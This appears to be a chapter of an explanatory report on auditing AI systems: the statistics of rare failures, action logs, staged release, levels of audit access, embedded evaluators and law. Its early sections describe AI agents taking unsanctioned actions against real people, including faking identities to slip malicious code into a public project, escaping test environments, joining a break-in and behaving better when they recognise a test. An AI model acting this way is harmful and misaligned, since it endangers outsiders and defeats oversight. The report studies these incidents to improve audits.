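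OpenAI says that, in preliminary experiments, models may be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and software it uses in its products. That figure is how far the rate can fall, not the average reduction. The report attributes the result to ChatGPT's software in one passage and to the software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in another. If a 100-fold reduction holds, it is reassuring about any single use, but a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 100 test runs would still occur in 1 of 10,000 uses, or 100 times in a million.

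### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

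If the runs were independent, the underlying rate would probably lie between about 4 and 15 percent. But the average combines very different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The rate also depends on the test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also took such actions in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation.

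The runs were not independent either. One agent left accounts and files on the internet with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them. A single agent's sustained activity accounts for most of the 19 unsanctioned actions. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real and when they thought the targets were part of the exercise. A bank could not use the 8.2 percent figure to predict how often its assistant will misbehave, but the figure does show that such behaviour was not extremely rare under AISI's conditions.

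### What a clean record can establish

Auditors more often have to interpret a test in which nothing went wrong. Suppose the loan assistant completes $n$ tests without a serious failure. If each test fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

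After 1,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The bank would need about three million clean tests to lower that limit to one in a million. AISI's 44 clean runs with five models are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6.6 percent, even assuming all five models have the same rate.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If agents share a server and can influence one another, a whole batch may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, 1,000 agents in batches of 50 provide only 20 independent observations. Even if all 20 batches passed, the failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent of batches, and each failure would involve 50 agents.

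It also assumes that test conditions match real use, and evaluation awareness can undermine that assumption. Suppose the assistant recognises 90 percent of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 100 tests measure how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test. The upper limit on its failure rate in that situation rises to about 3 percent, or 30,000 failures in a million uses.

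Situations that the tests never reached are harder to allow for. If a share $q$ of real uses leads to them, the overall failure rate is

$$r = (1-q)\,r_{\text{tested}} + q\,r_{\text{untested}}.$$

The tests provide no information about $r_{\text{untested}}$. Suppose 1 percent of a million uses involve situations the bank did not test, and the assistant fails in half of those uses. It will then fail 5,000 times, even if it never fails in the tested situations.

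Longer tasks also make a serious error more likely. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error at each step has a 0.2 percent chance of making one in 20 steps, but a 39 percent chance in 5,000 steps. These figures assume that the risk per step stays the same. At OpenAI, the risk may have risen as agents ran out of legitimate options and met other agents.

Test conditions can also make a model look worse than it will be in use. Both OpenAI and AISI had removed safeguards to find out what the models could do, and most of the bank's customers will not ask its assistant to attack software. Repeating the same tests would make the results more precise but would not show how far they apply to the bank, so the auditor also needs evidence from real use.

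### Complete action logs

A useful log records every instruction, action and result, the time of each, messages between agents, and the model and settings in use. Investigators at OpenAI had to reconstruct several of these details. Records of some of the agents' activity were missing, often because the agents' working environments had restarted, so the log should also be stored outside those environments.

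Storing the agent's transcript elsewhere is not enough if the agent can influence what goes into it. A hash would reveal a change to a stored entry, but not an entry that was false when the agent wrote it. The bank should therefore compare the transcript with records from systems the agent does not control, such as the network, the loan database and outside services. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in partly because the login details they had collected matched those that Hugging Face had identified as stolen. OpenAI's server name had also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

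Somebody also has to act on the logs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI believes its new system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company designed that system after it knew what to look for, so this is weak evidence that the system would catch a different kind of incident.

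### Staged release

The bank could first let a few branches use the assistant, with limited permissions, and expand only if the logs show no serious problem. Suppose the assistant fails once in 10,000 uses. A test of 1,000 cases has about a 10 percent chance of revealing a failure. A first stage of 30,000 real uses has a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one, with about three failures expected, compared with 100 in a million uses.

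These figures assume that the bank notices every failure. If it notices only half, the chance of detecting at least one in the first stage falls to 78 percent. The first branches may also differ from the rest. If they handle only simple loans, the bank will learn little about how the assistant handles business loans. Nor may a stage with ten agents be enough to predict what a thousand will do together. Before each stage, the bank should decide which failures would stop the expansion and test that it can switch the assistant off quickly. A staged release exposes some customers to the risk, so it makes sense only where the bank can correct the likely errors.

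### Incident reports and outside investigation

One bank may never see a rare failure that several banks together would notice. Banks can pool this evidence through incident reports, especially if the reports include near misses such as the early warnings at OpenAI. A report should also state the number of runs or uses. AISI published this number, so readers can calculate a rate and question it. METR reports only that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI had some quantitative details removed, so the rate is too uncertain to compare with AISI's.

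An outside investigator can test the company's explanation, as METR did by examining the agents' motives. But the agreed terms limited what METR could examine. OpenAI set the period, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resembled ones METR had already published. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says the company removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

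The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants a fuller inquiry to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months.

METR also acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its findings. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and suggested requiring this by law after sufficiently serious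 incidents if companies do not agree voluntarily.

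## The access, evidence and authority an audit needs

METR could study the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access. An auditor hired by the bank to examine its loan assistant would similarly depend on other companies. The bank can share its own files, but the model's developer, the cloud company and the credit bureau can refuse to share theirs unless a contract or a law requires it.

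### What each kind of access adds

Casper and colleagues argue that audits based on queries alone are not rigorous, partly because queries are a poor way to find rare failures. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which small changes to an input push the model fastest towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by making such calculations on open models, whose weights they had, then trying the attacks on the closed ones.

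An auditor can also alter the model's activations directly. This test is stricter than ordinary use because some of the failures it produces may not correspond to any real input. Passing it therefore gives more assurance than passing a test that only alters the input text.

An auditor with white-box access can also fine-tune the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples has almost entirely undone this training. A refusal in a black-box test is therefore weak evidence about what a thief could do with the weights.

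Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot doesn't seem to pander. With white-box access, the auditor can test whether classifiers can recover the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The failure of a single classifier is weaker evidence, because the activations may hold the information in a form it cannot detect.

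Outside-the-box access helps an auditor decide what to test. If the documents show that everyone who rated the model's answers during training came from one country, the auditor can look for that country's biases. Internal test results show which risks the developer has already examined. Researchers who inspected widely used training datasets found images of child sexual abuse that others had overlooked. Outside-the-box access is also the only kind that helps with criteria such as Birch's permission to use its loan file.

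### Four levels of assurance

Companies rarely grant all of this access, so readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor had to accept without checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers. They range from a level at which the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements to one at which the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to deceive.

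Suppose a developer claims that it trained its model only on the data it declared, and that customers use that model unchanged. The levels would provide the following evidence:

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Evidence for the claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, and the company's written statements about training | The statements may be false, and customers may get another model |
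| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training logs and data, records of computing use, staff interviews, statistical comparison with the model in service | Undeclared data may lie outside the samples |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models and training data, detailed accounts of computing use, continuous monitoring | Small undeclared runs may escape notice, or someone may have tampered with the monitoring |
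| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | The company may have a method of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. They considered AAL-1 achievable in January 2026 and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

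At AAL-1, the auditor can report only that the developer says it used no other data. An AAL-2 auditor can catch careless or selective reporting in the records examined, but assumes that those records are typical and that nobody is actively lying. Brundage and colleagues expect that even an AAL-2 auditor would miss a training run the company had concealed.

At AAL-3, accounting for computing use is meant to expose such runs. The auditor compares the computing power the developer had with the work it says it did, and looks for computation that the declared work doesn't explain. Suppose a developer declares one training run on 10 trillion tokens and the auditor can account for 99 percent of the computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the missing 1 percent could cover another 100 billion tokens. A newspaper archive of a million articles, at 1,000 tokens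 each, has only 1 billion. The auditor could therefore rule out a second large training run but not the use of the archive.

An audit's claims about the model in service can become false with the next software update. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and want the finding to expire automatically when those conditions change. They suggest examining slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and continuously monitoring the model's behaviour in service.

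An auditor with one narrow question may not need everything a level includes. For example, the auditor could compare the hashes of two model files even in an audit that otherwise relies on what the company says.

### The audit gap

A law can also demand assurances that no auditor has the access to check. Seth and Sankarapu call this mismatch the audit gap. For each law or guideline $i$, they estimate $A_i$, the access that the required evidence presumes, and $V_i$, the access that independent evaluators can get in practice. There is a gap when

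$$V_i < A_i.$$

They rate a law green if there is no gap, amber if special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if evaluators do not yet have the necessary access on any large scale. Their inventory lists 17 laws, treaties and guidelines adopted since 2019, plus four entries for comparison. None of the seven main cases is entirely green. Singapore's AI Verify comes closest because most of its tests concern measurable properties such as robustness and demographic bias.

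California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish assessments of catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents within 15 days, but it does not require an outside audit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required one, but the governor vetoed it.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their ratings depend partly on judgement. They decided what access evaluators normally have using voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, before companies began inviting evaluators to work in their offices. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text. When they changed the ratings of the five most debatable entries, 17 of the 21 still had a gap for at least one kind of claim.

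Some of the problems are more serious than borderline ratings. SB 53 and the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models have the same access code, for queries and documents, but SB 53 is rated red and the EU rules amber. The colour must therefore reflect something besides the two access levels in the definition. Seth and Sankarapu also count four red entries in their text, although their table has three. They write that SB 53 contains no civil penalties, but it allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

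Their scale also ranks access from queries, through documents and partial access, to full white-box access. It is based on Casper and colleagues' categories, which do not form such a ranking. For a question about a licence, an auditor would be worse off with the weights than with the documents, although the scale ranks weights higher.

### Why Seth and Sankarapu want mechanistic evidence

Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from inside the model because a hidden objective may never show up in tests. They cite a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, in which linear probes separated honest answers from deliberately deceptive ones with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999. The probes caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the honest ones. Evaluators working under current laws would not have the activations needed to repeat the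 study.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot. A developer might claim, for example, that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. It would support this with ordinary tests and three kinds of internal evidence:

1. A probe that recognises the dangerous requests with an AUC of at least 0.95.
2. A patching experiment that finds components whose removal makes the model refuse much less often.
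3. A comparison showing that the probe's direction or the relevant circuit appeared during safety training and not before.

An outside verifier would repeat all three in a secure enclave with a fixed computing budget, and publish the result even if the attempt failed. An independent body would set the minimum scores so that the developer could not negotiate lower ones. Seth and Sankarapu think that the probes, and patching on smaller models, would work today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full procedure is not feasible for the largest ones.

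To address the objection that regulators might simply replace one kind of weak evidence with another, they require the three results to agree, which makes a chance success less likely. They acknowledge that a developer could still train a model to pass all three.

The pilot also tests an easier claim than the one that motivates it. A verifier can check on examples whether a model refuses certain requests. Whether the model has any hidden objective is a much broader question, and the pilot excludes claims that nobody can test this way. If the pilot succeeded, it would provide better evidence about refusals but would not establish that the model has no hidden objective.

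For other criteria, the proposed evidence would not help at all. All three results would be the same for Alder and Birch, and they would not change if the bank's officers stopped reading the files before approving loans. Seth and Sankarapu's table of claims covers bias, robustness, capabilities, hidden objectives and deception, which all concern the model's behaviour or computation. Auditors can get the missing evidence on permission, server security and human oversight only by obtaining records and watching people at work.

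### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Before that, evaluators had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use.

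Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR had already used evidence beyond the model in a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, including internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

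A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

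The evaluators' access is extensive by past standards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, reports that this includes relevant code and datasets, records of training runs, and queries to intermediate versions of models. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, though not just because it is unfavourable.

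This resembles AAL-2 more than AAL-3, because the evaluators can investigate only what is within the agreed scope. If OpenAI had trained a model on undeclared data in a run outside that scope, the evaluators would have no right to look for it.

### The dispute over talking to staff

Employees can tell evaluators which records to ask for, but OpenAI restricts conversations between them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read employees' Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such arrangements,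 that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Evaluators also face limits on what they can publish. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but considers it well short of what Altman promised.

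A dispute in October makes these rules more important. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If he is right, evaluators may learn less from interviews, even where the rules allow them.

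### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

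Nonprofits can avoid some of this conflict by using their own money. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to ties that are not financial. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit.

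Social ties do not show that METR's findings are wrong, and its report on OpenAI included much that was embarrassing to the company. Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors because it dislikes their questions.

### What the law can compel

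The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and did not create such supervisors. According to NPR, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four assessments as supporting this commitment.

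The main arrangements differ in what evidence they require and who can demand it:

| Arrangement | Evidence beyond the model | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An outside assessment of safety practices, with no fixed list of records | Nobody |
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Internal documents, training records and interviews, within each company's terms | Nobody, apart from any rights in the contract |
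| California's SB 53 | Published risk assessments and incident reports | The state, but no outside auditor |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a training-data summary | The European Commission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation, event logs, human oversight and monitoring after launch | National authorities, once the duties apply |

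The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, in force since August 2026, are the strongest of these. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. These powers belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so an auditor working for the bank cannot use them.

The high-risk rules would be more useful for auditing the bank because they cover credit scoring. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes three layers of explanation duties. The provider must prepare technical documentation and give the bank instructions for interpreting and overseeing the system. The bank must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the people affected. Other articles of the Act require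 automatic event logs and a plan for monitoring the system after launch, which an auditor would need to check for drift or reconstruct a disputed decision. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so until they apply the auditor may have to obtain these records by contract.

Sovrano and colleagues score ten explanation methods on how well they fit the explanation duties. SHAP gets full marks for including only features that influence the output and omitting none that do. Bilodeau and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on those marks for predicting how the output would respond to a change. Sovrano and colleagues started with ChatGPT's estimates of the scores and revised all of them. They warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

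American lawmakers have also considered rules for auditors. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors through which people could report misconduct. SB 813, from the same year, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Registration or approval could help a bank choose a competent auditor, but the auditor would still need a right to see the developer's files.

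Courts can grant that right once something has gone wrong. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In American lawsuits, each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other. These demands may eventually bring out evidence that no evaluator has seen, but the process is slow, and much of the evidence may remain confidential.

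### Leaks, capture and false reassurance

Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, because an auditor who can copy the weights or read the training code could leak them or have them stolen. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later systematically probed METR's public servers. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a small organisation that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target.

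To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then send them to the company to run on the real one. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, and sign contracts with penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

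Working on the company's premises creates a different risk, because the company could watch the tests and prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that also prevent the company from observing or influencing the auditor's work. Making an auditor run everything on ordinary company computers, with company staff nearby, protects the company's secrets but somewhat weakens the audit.

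Auditors may also become too dependent on their clients to criticise them. In other industries, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's yearly fees. AI auditors would find it hard to stay below that level. If one firm audited all six companies that signed the White House accord, charged them equally and had no other clients, each would provide about 17 percent of its fees.

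Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could take on work outside advanced AI. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and research into ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the audited company. For AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. Even then, an auditor who hopes the company will grant access again has a reason to be lenient.

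A limited audit can also make people more confident than its evidence justifies. If all four of OpenAI's evaluators published favourable reports, customers might hear that independent experts had examined OpenAI and found it safe. But none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI had permission to use its training data or how well it protects its weights against theft, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run.

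Casper and colleagues conclude that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing the auditor's access and methods. Apollo negotiated the right to explain its limits publicly, which should help careful readers of its reports. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to count a company's refusal of access against it unless the company adequately justifies the refusal, as auditors already do in other fields.
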